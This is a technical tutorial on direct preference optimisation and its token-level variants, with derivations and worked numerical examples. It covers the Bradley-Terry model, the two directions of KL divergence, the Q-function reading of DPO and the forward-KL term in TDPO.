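# Token-level direct preference optimisation and its risk-aware variants

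## Preference pairs, reference models and the DPO loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on people's comparisons between its answers. Each training example consists of a prompt and two responses, one of which somebody preferred. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a shorter alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate reward model to score responses, then train the language model by trial and error to earn high scores. DPO replaces both stages by training the language model to reduce a single loss, a number calculated from the comparisons.

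Later versions of DPO work on single tokens, the units of text a language model generates. They measure and limit how far training has moved the model from its starting point at every token position. Some also give the worst possible outcomes more weight than an average would. All of them start from the derivation below.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) divides the training that follows pretraining into three methods. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate good answers. Preference fine-tuning, which includes DPO, is in his view largely about style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. The newest method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, trains the model on tasks whose answers a program can check.

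### Tokens, pairs and the reference model

A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, a language model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write a response, a program draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and repeats, until the draw yields a special end token. The probability of a whole response $y$ is therefore a product:

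$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(y^t\mid x,y^{<t})$$

Here $y^t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y^{<t}$ is all the tokens before it. A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.36. Nearly every formula in this field uses logarithms because they turn this product into a sum. All logarithms here are natural. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the language model being trained, viewed as a rule that gives each possible next token a probability.

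In the standard method, a supervised fine-tuned model writes two responses to a prompt and a labeller picks the better one. The preferred response is $y_w$ (for "win") and the rejected one is $y_l$ (for "lose"). Researchers often reuse public collections of such pairs instead. For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues used an Anthropic dataset of 170,000 conversations, each ending in two responses from an unidentified language model.

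The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the model from which training starts, usually the supervised fine-tuned model, so the policy and reference model are identical at the first step. When the model that generated the pairs is unavailable, as with the Anthropic data, Rafailov and colleagues fine-tune another model on only the preferred responses and freeze it as the reference, so that it could at least plausibly have generated the responses in the data.

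Comparisons are noisy, and a training method has to allow for this. In a human study in the same paper, raters who compared summaries from two models of similar quality agreed with one another 65 per cent of the time; where one of the two models was clearly worse, they agreed 87 per cent of the time. The Bradley-Terry model captures that pattern. It supposes that each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends on the gap between their rewards:

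$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. With rewards of 2 and 1, the gap is 1 and the first response is preferred with probability 0.73. A gap of 3 gives 0.95, and no gap gives 0.5. Rewards of 102 and 101 also give 0.73, because the gap is still 1. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the zero point of the reward, and DPO uses this freedom.

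The Bradley-Terry model is an assumption about human preferences and can be wrong. It gives each response one score per prompt, so it cannot represent circular preferences, where most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

### Two directions of KL divergence

To say how far the policy has moved from the reference model, one compares their probabilities. The log-ratio of a token or a response is $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. It is zero where the two models agree, 0.69 where the policy gives twice the probability, and −0.69 where it gives half. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence averages such log-ratios, and the result depends on which model supplies the weights of the average. For the next token $z$ at one position:

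$$\text{reverse: } \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_z \pi_\theta(z)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}$$

$$\text{forward: } \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)=\sum_z \pi_{\text{ref}}(z)\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_\theta(z)}$$

Both are zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Suppose the text so far is "The film was" and the vocabulary has only three tokens. Policy A assigns very little probability to a word that has a probability of one half under the reference model. Policy B still assigns substantial probability to both sensible words, but now also assigns some to a nonsensical one.

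| Next token | Reference model | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| fine | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| purple | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| **Reverse KL** | | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| **Forward KL** | | 1.57 | 0.28 |

Reverse KL penalises the two mistakes about equally, while forward KL penalises the lost word nearly six times as much as the nonsense, because the two divergences weight the words differently. Policy A gives "fine" a forty-ninth of its former probability; forward KL weights the logarithm of that ratio by 0.49 and reverse KL by only 0.01. For "purple", reverse KL gives the larger weight, because the policy uses the word often and the reference model hardly ever does.

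When one model gives a token zero probability, one KL divergence can be infinite while the other stays finite. If policy A drops "fine" and moves its probability to "good", forward KL is infinite but reverse KL rises only to 0.68. If instead the reference model had given "purple" zero probability and the policy had given it any probability above zero, reverse KL would be infinite and forward KL would stay finite.

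This is why forward KL is usually called "mass-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking" (a mode is a peak of the distribution). *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) connects forward KL with the ordinary training of language models on a corpus. A model that gave zero probability to any sequence in the corpus would incur an infinite penalty, so training keeps the model's distribution broad.

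It is easy to read too much into the labels, though. Reverse KL does penalise a policy for collapsing onto a single mode. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on diffusion models, argues that it doesn't, because a token with probability zero contributes zero to the sum. But the probability taken from "fine" moves to other words, which in the example incurs a penalty of 0.68. Unlike forward KL's, this penalty does not grow without limit as a word's probability approaches zero. Pinsker's inequality guarantees that a divergence below $\delta$ keeps every probability within $\sqrt{\delta/2}$ of its target. *TMPO* credits this guarantee to forward KL, but it also holds for reverse KL, so it is no reason to prefer either direction.

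A broader output distribution is not always better. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared forward and reverse KL penalties in reinforcement learning on mathematics, using a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and reverse KL did better. According to the paper, forward KL probably kept the model's choices more spread out than mathematical reasoning needs. The comparison covers one small model on one kind of task, and the result may well not carry over to open-ended dialogue.

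### From a reward objective to a loss on pairs

The derivation of DPO begins with the objective that RLHF already used. For prompts $x$ from a data set $\mathcal{D}$, find the policy with the highest average reward, less a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

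This is the reverse KL over whole responses, and beta sets how strongly the objective penalises departure from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: a learned reward model is accurate only on texts like those it was trained on, and without the penalty a policy may produce only a single high-scoring answer.

In the second step the problem gets an exact solution. For one prompt, dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum, that of the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})-r/\beta$ over the policy's own responses. One can write $r/\beta$ as $\log e^{r/\beta}$ and move it into the denominator, which becomes $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. These numbers do not sum to one over all responses, so divide them by their sum $Z(x)$:

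$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The quantity to minimise is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. It multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescales the results to sum to one.

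Suppose the reference model gives two responses probability 0.5 each and their rewards are 1 and 0. The optimal policy gives them probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 with $\beta=5$, and 0.73 and 0.27 with $\beta=1$. With $\beta=0.1$, the odds are about 22,000 to one. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves for the same objective that the optimal policy gives every option nonzero probability as long as the reference model does, and concludes that the policy cannot collapse. The theorem is sound, but at $\beta=0.1$ the weaker response has a probability of about 0.00005, so sampling would almost never produce it.

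The closed form is of little direct use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response and even estimating it is expensive. The third step therefore reads the equation backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The reward of a response is beta times its log-ratio, plus a normalising term that is intractable but depends only on the prompt.

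Then comes the step that makes the method practical. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and the two responses in a pair answer the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, and in the subtraction it cancels. What remains is a probability of preference in terms of two language models. Rafailov and colleagues put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of the unknown optimum and fit it to the labellers' choices by maximum likelihood. Write $\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ for the implicit reward, the one that the policy's own log-ratio defines. The loss is then

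$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where the average runs over the pairs in the data.

To compute the DPO loss, a program runs each response in the data through the policy and the reference model and adds up the token log-probabilities under each. The policy generates no text during training.

Writing the reward as a log-ratio can represent every reward, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. Two rewards that differ only by such a term produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that each family of these equivalent rewards contains exactly one member of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The proof requires two mild conditions: $\beta$ must be positive, and the reference model must give every response a probability above zero.

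Other assumptions in the derivation are stronger. The closed form is optimal over all possible distributions, but a network can represent only some of them, and the last step assumes that the labellers' preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the KL constraint becomes only implicit, through the presence of the reference model. No term of the loss measures a KL divergence, so experiments must establish whether the trained policy stays close to the reference model.

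### What the gradient does

The gradient of the loss determines the direction in which a training step changes the model:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The second bracket pushes the preferred response up and the rejected one down. The factor in front of it, $\sigma(\cdot)$, is a weight between 0 and 1, large when the implicit rewards put the pair in the wrong order and small when they already have it right by a wide margin. (The appendix of the DPO paper swaps the two responses in this derivation. The main text has it right, and so do Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*.)

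At the start of training, every log-ratio is zero and every pair has weight 0.5. The weight rises to 0.95 if the rejected response's implicit reward is 3 higher than the preferred response's. If it is 3 lower, the weight falls to 0.05 and the pair contributes little to the gradient.

Beta determines how far the policy has to move to produce a given gap in implicit reward. At 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues, a gap of 3 in implicit reward is a gap of 30 between the log-ratios, which means that the policy has shifted the odds between the two responses by a factor of about ten trillion. If each response is a hundred tokens long, changing the probability of each token by only about 15 per cent is enough to produce this shift.

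The DPO paper has some evidence that the weight is more than a refinement. Unlikelihood training, an older method, raises the log-probability of preferred responses and lowers that of rejected ones without such a weight. A model trained this way to summarise Reddit posts produced a few sensible words and then "when" repeatedly. The paper attributes this to the unconstrained lowering of probabilities, which is plausible, since a log-probability can fall forever and nothing in that loss limits the fall. The paper prints only two such samples, but reports that the outputs were generally meaningless and leaves the method out of its summary and dialogue comparisons for that reason.

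With the weight, DPO worked well on models of up to six billion parameters, the largest in the original experiments. With GPT-4 as judge, its summaries beat human-written ones about 61 per cent of the time, against 57 per cent for PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF. In direct comparisons, human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58 per cent of the time. These margins are modest, but even matching PPO would have been a good result, because DPO replaces a reinforcement-learning pipeline with a single loss.

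### Generation as a series of decisions

So far, we have treated a whole response as one choice with one probability and one reward, which in reinforcement learning is a bandit problem. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) point out in *From r to Q* that this doesn't match how models generate text or how RLHF trains them. Models generate text token by token, and the usual RLHF algorithms also work token by token, even though the reward model scores only the finished text.

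The alternative is to describe text generation as a decision process. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, $s_t=[x,y^{<t}]$, and the action $a_t$ is the next token $y^t$. Appending that token gives the next state, so the transition is deterministic. For example, adding "not" to "The film was" always gives "The film was not". Only the sampling of the token involves chance. The process stops at the end token, and there is no further reward.

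Three quantities describe how good things look from inside such a process. Zeng and colleagues define them for a policy $\pi$ and rewards $R_t$ that may arrive at any token:

$$Q_\pi(s_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k\ge 0}R_{t+k}\,\Big|\,s_t,a_t\Big],\qquad V_\pi(s_t)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q_\pi(s_t,a)\big],\qquad A_\pi(s_t,a_t)=Q_\pi(s_t,a_t)-V_\pi(s_t)$$

$Q$ is the total reward to expect after writing a certain token now and leaving the rest to the policy. $V$ is the total to expect before that token is known. The advantage $A$ is the difference, or how much better the token is than what the policy would have written on average. (The general definition also discounts later rewards; Zeng and colleagues set the discount factor to 1, which removes it.)

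Take a prompt that asks for a kind verdict on a film in two tokens, with the whole reward arriving after the second.

| Response | Probability of first token | Probability of second token | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| very good | 0.6 | 0.75 | 4 |
| very bad | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0 |
| not bad | 0.4 | 0.5 | 3 |
| not good | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 |

The expected return after "very" is $0.75\times4+0.25\times0=3$, so $Q$ for "very" is 3. For "not" it is $0.5\times3+0.5\times1=2$. The value of the prompt is $0.6\times3+0.4\times2=2.6$, so "very" has an advantage of +0.4 and "not" has an advantage of −0.6. After "not", the value is 2, and "bad" has an advantage of +1.

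"Not bad" is a decent response that begins with a poor token. "Not" is poor only under this policy. If the policy always followed "not" with "bad", the $Q$ of "not" would be 3, the same as for "very". The two advantages in "not bad" add up to 0.4, which is the response's reward of 3 minus the policy's expected reward of 2.6 before the first token.

The arithmetic so far started from known rewards, but preference pairs contain no rewards. They record only which of two responses a person preferred, such as "very good" over "not bad". With real responses, one such judgement covers several hundred tokens on each side, and only a few of them decide the preference. This raises the question of how much a training method can learn about the model's token choices from judgements of whole responses.

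## Two ways to read the Bradley-Terry model token by token

The Bradley-Terry model gives the chance that a person prefers one whole response to another. Applying it to single tokens requires dividing a response's reward among its tokens, and two papers from 2024 do this differently. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues show that ordinary DPO already contains such a division, because beta times a token's log-ratio is an advantage, and they leave the loss unchanged. Zeng and colleagues measure the advantage against a different baseline, which adds a KL divergence at every position to the formula. Their method, token-level direct preference optimisation (TDPO), builds on that formula.

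Both formulas reproduce the Bradley-Terry probabilities exactly, but they assign credit to different tokens and have different target policies. A small example shows this using two-token responses, where each token is either a or b. The reference model gives a and b probability 0.5 each at both positions, beta is 1, and the rewards are as follows.

| Response | aa | ab | ba | bb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
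| Reward | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The rewards of aa and bb differ by 1, so under the Bradley-Terry model people prefer aa to bb with probability 0.731.

### The log-ratio as an advantage

The Q-function reading, as the account in *From r to Q* may be called for short, starts from the same objective as DPO. The log-ratio of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, so the objective splits into a reward and a penalty at each position:

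$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}R(s_t,a_t)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}\Big]$$

Here $R(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for one token, and the token rewards add up to the reward $r(x,y)$ of the response.

One can solve this problem backwards from the end of the text. Let $V^*(s)$ be the most that any policy can achieve from the text $s$ onwards, counting future rewards and future penalties. For a finished response it is zero. Writing token $a$ is then worth $Q^*(s,a)=R(s,a)+V^*(s')$, where $s'$ is the text with $a$ appended. At the last position, this leaves a single choice with known payoffs, which is the problem DPO solves for whole responses, and the solution has the same form. Solving the last position gives the values one position earlier, and so on back to the prompt:

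$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{(Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s))/\beta},\qquad V^*(s)=\beta\log\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}$$

(The paper folds the term $\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ into $Q^*$. Keeping it separate changes none of the results.)

In the example, a response that starts with *a* can earn 2 or 0. The reference model would earn 1 on average from there, but $V^*$ is $\log(0.5e^2+0.5e^0)=1.43$, because the policy gains more by favouring the better token than it loses to the penalty. After *b*, both continuations earn 1, so $V^*$ is 1. For the prompt itself, $V^*$ is 1.24. The optimal policy therefore writes *a* first with probability 0.607 and follows it with another *a* with probability 0.881, so it produces *aa* with probability 0.534.

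DPO's closed form for whole responses also gives 0.534, because both calculations solve the same objective. *From Credit Assignment to Entropy Regularization* (2018) proved the corresponding result for sequence models with an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, instead of the KL penalty. The proof uses the same induction from the last token backwards.

Taking the logarithm of the optimal policy gives the central equation of the Q-function reading:

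$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=Q^*(s_t,a_t)-V^*(s_t)=R(s_t,a_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t)$$

The difference $Q^*-V^*$ is the token's advantage under the optimal KL-penalised policy. It differs slightly from the ordinary advantage, in which $V$ is the policy's average $Q$. Here $V^*$ is that average minus $\beta$ times the reverse KL at that position.

Now add up the equation over all the tokens of a response. Every intermediate value appears twice, once with a plus sign as the value after one token and once with a minus sign as the value before the next, so it drops out. Sums of this kind telescope. Only the two ends remain, and the value at the end of the response is zero:

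$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=r(x,y)-V^*(x)$$

The two responses in a pair share a prompt, so $V^*(x)$ cancels from the comparison. It is the same quantity as $\beta\log Z(x)$, which cancels in the original derivation. In the example, the two tokens of aa have advantages of 0.19 and 0.57, which add up to 0.76, the reward of 2 minus the $V^*(x)$ of 1.24. The tokens of bb have advantages of −0.24 and 0, so the totals differ by exactly 1.

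In this sense, ordinary DPO is already a token-level method. Its loss was always a sum of token log-ratios. The new derivation gives the same loss but adds an interpretation of each term at the optimum.

Rafailov and colleagues also prove that each token reward function corresponds to exactly one $Q^*$, and vice versa. The proof again works backwards from finished responses, and it relies on the fact that a growing text never returns to an earlier state. A language model's logits, the raw scores it turns into next-token probabilities, can serve as such a $Q^*$, so any language model is the optimal policy for some reward function.

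The theorem also applies to a network with random weights, which is optimal for some meaningless reward. It therefore gives no reason by itself to think that a trained model's log-ratios track what labellers care about. In the paper's account, that depends on the training data, which determine how close the learned advantage comes to the true one.

### Log-ratios in edited summaries

Rafailov and colleagues used DPO to train Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, on summaries of Reddit posts. To see how the log-ratios varied across tokens, they planted errors in correct summaries and coloured each token by its log-ratio.

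In the main example, the writer of a post had asked for a salary between 38k and 45k and received an offer of 38k for an entry-level job. The edited summary changes this to an offer of 250k for a management position. Both errors stood out in the colouring, while the other tokens kept about the same values as in the correct summary. The management position stood out even though it is less surprising after a salary of 250k. In two further posts, the planted errors "busted knee" and "iPhone" also stood out. The log-ratios ranked the correct summary above the edited one in all three examples.

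The training data contained only judgements of whole summaries, so this is a real sign of credit assignment, the attribution of a result to the steps that caused it. But the evidence is three hand-picked examples that readers have to judge by eye, and the paper doesn't count how often correct words stand out by mistake. The planted errors are also unusual words in their context, so DPO may simply have lowered the probability of unusual words. Summaries with true but unexpected details would help separate the two explanations. The paper describes the finding as qualitative and recommends a larger study.

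A second experiment tests the theory's implication that a search for probable text under a DPO model is also a search for valuable text, with no separate value model. Suppose a search program scores a partial text by adding its reward so far, its log-probability under the reference model and the value of the rest. Substituting the central equation into this sum makes the values telescope, which leaves only the log-probability of the text under $\pi^*$, plus a constant.

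Beam search, the standard way to look for probable text, keeps several of the most probable partial texts and extends them all, instead of sampling one token at a time. With five beams, the DPO model's win rate against the human-preferred summaries rose by 10 to 15 per cent, with GPT-4 judging 256 test prompts. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the fall to over-optimisation, in which a search finds text that exploits errors in the learned reward. A six-billion-parameter model trained with PPO showed a similar pattern, but its decline began after two beams.

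These results fit the theory, but they support it less strongly than they appear to, because beam search can improve text even from models that were not trained on preference pairs. The comparisons cover only DPO and PPO models. Running beam search on the supervised model would show how much of the gain is due to DPO.

The Q-function reading also explains a method for steering a large model with a small one. Developers fine-tune the small model, then multiply the large model's next-token probabilities by a power of the ratio of the small model's probabilities after tuning to those before. If the log-ratio is an advantage, this raises the probability of tokens that are better than expected according to the small model's training. The paper derives this explanation algebraically but does not test it experimentally.

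### Reward or regret

Zeng and colleagues reach their token-level formula through the regret preference model, a different account of human judgement. It comes from research on agents that move through an environment, where people compare short segments of behaviour. Researchers usually assume that people prefer the segment in which the agent collects more reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, object that this ignores where a segment starts and ends. In their example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and stops just before the crash, while another shows a car that avoids crashing but gets scraped. The first car has not yet lost any reward, so the usual model predicts that people will prefer that clip.

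Their alternative compares each segment with the best possible behaviour. Where actions have certain results, the regret of a segment $\tau$ is

$$\text{regret}(\tau)=V^{\text{opt}}(\text{start})-\Big(\sum_t R_t+V^{\text{opt}}(\text{end})\Big)=-\sum_t A^{\text{opt}}(s_t,a_t)$$

where $V^{\text{opt}}$ and $A^{\text{opt}}$ are the value and advantage under the best possible policy, with no KL penalty. The car that is about to crash has a terrible end value and therefore a large regret. The chance of preferring a segment is the logistic function of the other segment's regret minus its own. The model assumes that people can recognise good decisions when they see them, and that they prefer a good decision with bad luck to a bad decision with good luck.

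Knox and colleagues tested this on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, who compared short routes of a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. The van earned 50 for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and lost a small amount for each move. Participants first learned these payoffs in dollars and practised driving the van. After excluding people who had not understood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

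The regret model predicted those choices better. Its average loss on held-out data was 0.57, against 0.62 for the model based on collected reward and 0.69 for a coin toss. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 0.57, 0.54 and 0.50 for the choices people made. Where two pairs of routes had the same difference in reward, the change in value from start to end still helped to predict which route people chose. The advantage is modest, and it was measured in people who knew the map and the payoffs, whereas a labeller comparing two essays has no such knowledge.

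For DPO's usual data, the two models are equivalent. Both responses start from the same prompt, so their start values cancel, and both are finished, so their end values are zero. Adding a given token always has the same result, so luck plays no part. Only the difference in total reward remains, which gives the Bradley-Terry model again. Knox and colleagues point out this special case. DPO's derivation therefore still holds if people judge finished responses by regret.

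The difference returns when people compare unfinished responses, or single turns in a conversation whose next message is up to the user. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) apply the regret model to turns in a chat, treating each whole response as one action. They take no position on whether to divide it into tokens. Chat system developers train a reward model on comparisons and then maximise its score for each response separately, as if later turns did not matter. If labellers already consider where an answer is likely to lead, the reward model has learned an advantage, and choosing the response with the highest score at each turn is exactly right.

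Using that advantage as a reward in a longer task is less safe. An exact optimal advantage would do no harm, because the best action in every state scores zero and every other action scores less. But small errors in a learned approximation can lead an agent to go on forever or to stop at once. In 1,080 runs on small grid worlds, Knox and colleagues compared acting directly on the learned advantage with treating it as a reward. The two procedures performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of those the bias towards or against stopping correctly predicted which would do better. A small positive error on every token would similarly favour long responses, even though text has no loops for an agent to circle in. DPO never maximises a learned reward, because it obtains its policy directly from the advantage.

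Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) had already turned the regret model into a training method in *Contrastive Preference Learning*. The method uses an entropy bonus instead of a KL penalty, so by the algebra of the previous pages, an action's advantage equals beta times its log-probability under the optimal policy. Substituting these log-probabilities into the regret model gives a loss that compares two recorded segments directly. The method needs no reward model or reinforcement learning, and it also covers tasks in which actions have uncertain results. For complete responses to one prompt, with the KL penalty restored, the same substitution gives the DPO loss. Contrastive preference learning thus already had the main idea of the Q-function reading, which is to fit the policy directly as an advantage, for decision processes in general.

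### Where TDPO's forward KL comes from

TDPO scores each token by its advantage under the reference model, $A_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$. This is the expected reward if the reference model continues the response after that token, $Q_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$, minus the average of $Q_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$ over tokens drawn from the reference model, $V_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$.

The derivation first assumes that the token rewards add up to the reward of the response. The values then telescope as before, this time to $\sum_t A_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}=r(x,y)-V_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(x)$, and the Bradley-Terry model becomes a comparison of summed advantages:

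$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\Big(\sum_{t}A_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}([x,y_1^{<t}],y_1^t)-\sum_{t}A_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}([x,y_2^{<t}],y_2^t)\Big)$$

Zeng and colleagues describe this as the equivalence of the Bradley-Terry model and the regret preference model. The algebra is correct, but "regret" is an imprecise name, because regret measures a shortfall from the best policy, whereas TDPO compares each token with the reference model, and a token can be better or worse than that baseline. The cancellation would work with any baseline that depends only on the text so far and is zero at the end, so the equivalence is no reason to prefer the reference model's values to any others.

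Next comes the objective. For each piece of text $s$ taken from the data, TDPO looks for the next-token distribution that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\big[A_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s,z)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

The penalty here is the reverse KL, as in DPO. The form comes from Trust Region Policy Optimization, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that improves a policy in limited steps. Since $V_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s)$ is the same for every next token, it has no influence on the choice, and the solution again has the familiar form:

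$$\pi^\dagger(z\mid s)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid s)\,e^{Q_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s,z)/\beta}}{Z(s)}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad Q_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s,z)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^\dagger(z\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid s)}+\beta\log Z(s)$$

At this point, DPO cancels its normalising term by subtracting one response's reward from the other's. This works because DPO has a single $Z(x)$ for the prompt, but TDPO has a $Z(s)$ for every position. Once two responses differ in one token, the text before each later position also differs, so their normalising terms differ and don't cancel. In the example, $\log Z$ is 1.43 after a and 1 after b.

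The way out is that the preference formula contains advantages, so one also has to subtract $V_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s)$ at every position. This value is the average of $Q_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$ over the reference model's next tokens:

$$V_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\log\frac{\pi^\dagger(z\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid s)}\Big]+\beta\log Z(s)=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi^\dagger(\cdot\mid s)\big)+\beta\log Z(s)$$

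The normalising term doesn't depend on the next token, so averaging leaves it as it is, and it cancels within the position. The average log-ratio under the reference model is, by definition, minus the forward KL. Subtracting gives

$$A_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s,z)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^\dagger(z\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid s)}+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi^\dagger(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

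Summed over the positions of a response, the second term is beta times the sequential KL divergence, $D_{\text{SeqKL}}(x,y;\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi^\dagger)$. TDPO's preference formula follows:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(u-\delta\big)$$

$$u=\beta\log\frac{\pi^\dagger(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^\dagger(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}$$

$$\delta=\beta D_{\text{SeqKL}}(x,y_2;\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi^\dagger)-\beta D_{\text{SeqKL}}(x,y_1;\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi^\dagger)$$

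The term $u$ is what DPO uses, and $\delta$ is new. Zeng and colleagues go on to build two training losses from this formula.

The only penalty in the objective is a reverse KL, which keeps the model close to the reference. The forward KL appears because the baseline is an average over the reference model's tokens. Advantages under the reference model must average to zero over those tokens, but the log-ratios average to minus the forward KL, so adding the forward KL brings the average to zero. The Q-function reading needs no such correction because its baseline $V^*$ is already beta times the logarithm of a normalising term.

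### Two policies from the same rewards

In the example, the reference model's reward after $a$ is 2 half the time and 0 half the time, for an average of 1. After $b$ it is always 1. The two first tokens therefore have equal value under TDPO, and $\pi^\dagger$ keeps the probability of each at 0.5. After $a$, the second token determines whether the reward is 2 or 0, and $\pi^\dagger$ gives a second $a$ probability 0.881. It therefore produces $aa$ with probability 0.440, compared with 0.534 for $\pi^*$.

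Both policies still give the same preference for aa over bb. For $\pi^*$, the log-ratios alone differ by 1. For $\pi^\dagger$, they differ by only 0.57, and the forward KL after token a adds the remaining 0.43. Without that term, DPO's formula applied to $\pi^\dagger$ would give a probability of 0.638 instead of the true 0.731.

The gap between 0.534 and 0.440 arises because $\pi^*$ accounts for its own later choices. The first a is worth more when the policy will usually follow it with another a. TDPO's objective instead values it as if the reference model were going to write the rest. $\pi^\dagger$ is therefore a one-step improvement on the reference model, not the optimum of the objective that RLHF and DPO start from, as the following figures show.

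| Policy | Probability of aa | Average reward | Reverse KL from reference | Reward minus KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.250 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| TDPO's target, $\pi^\dagger$ | 0.440 | 1.38 | 0.16 | 1.22 |
| KL-penalised optimum, $\pi^*$ | 0.534 | 1.46 | 0.22 | 1.24 |

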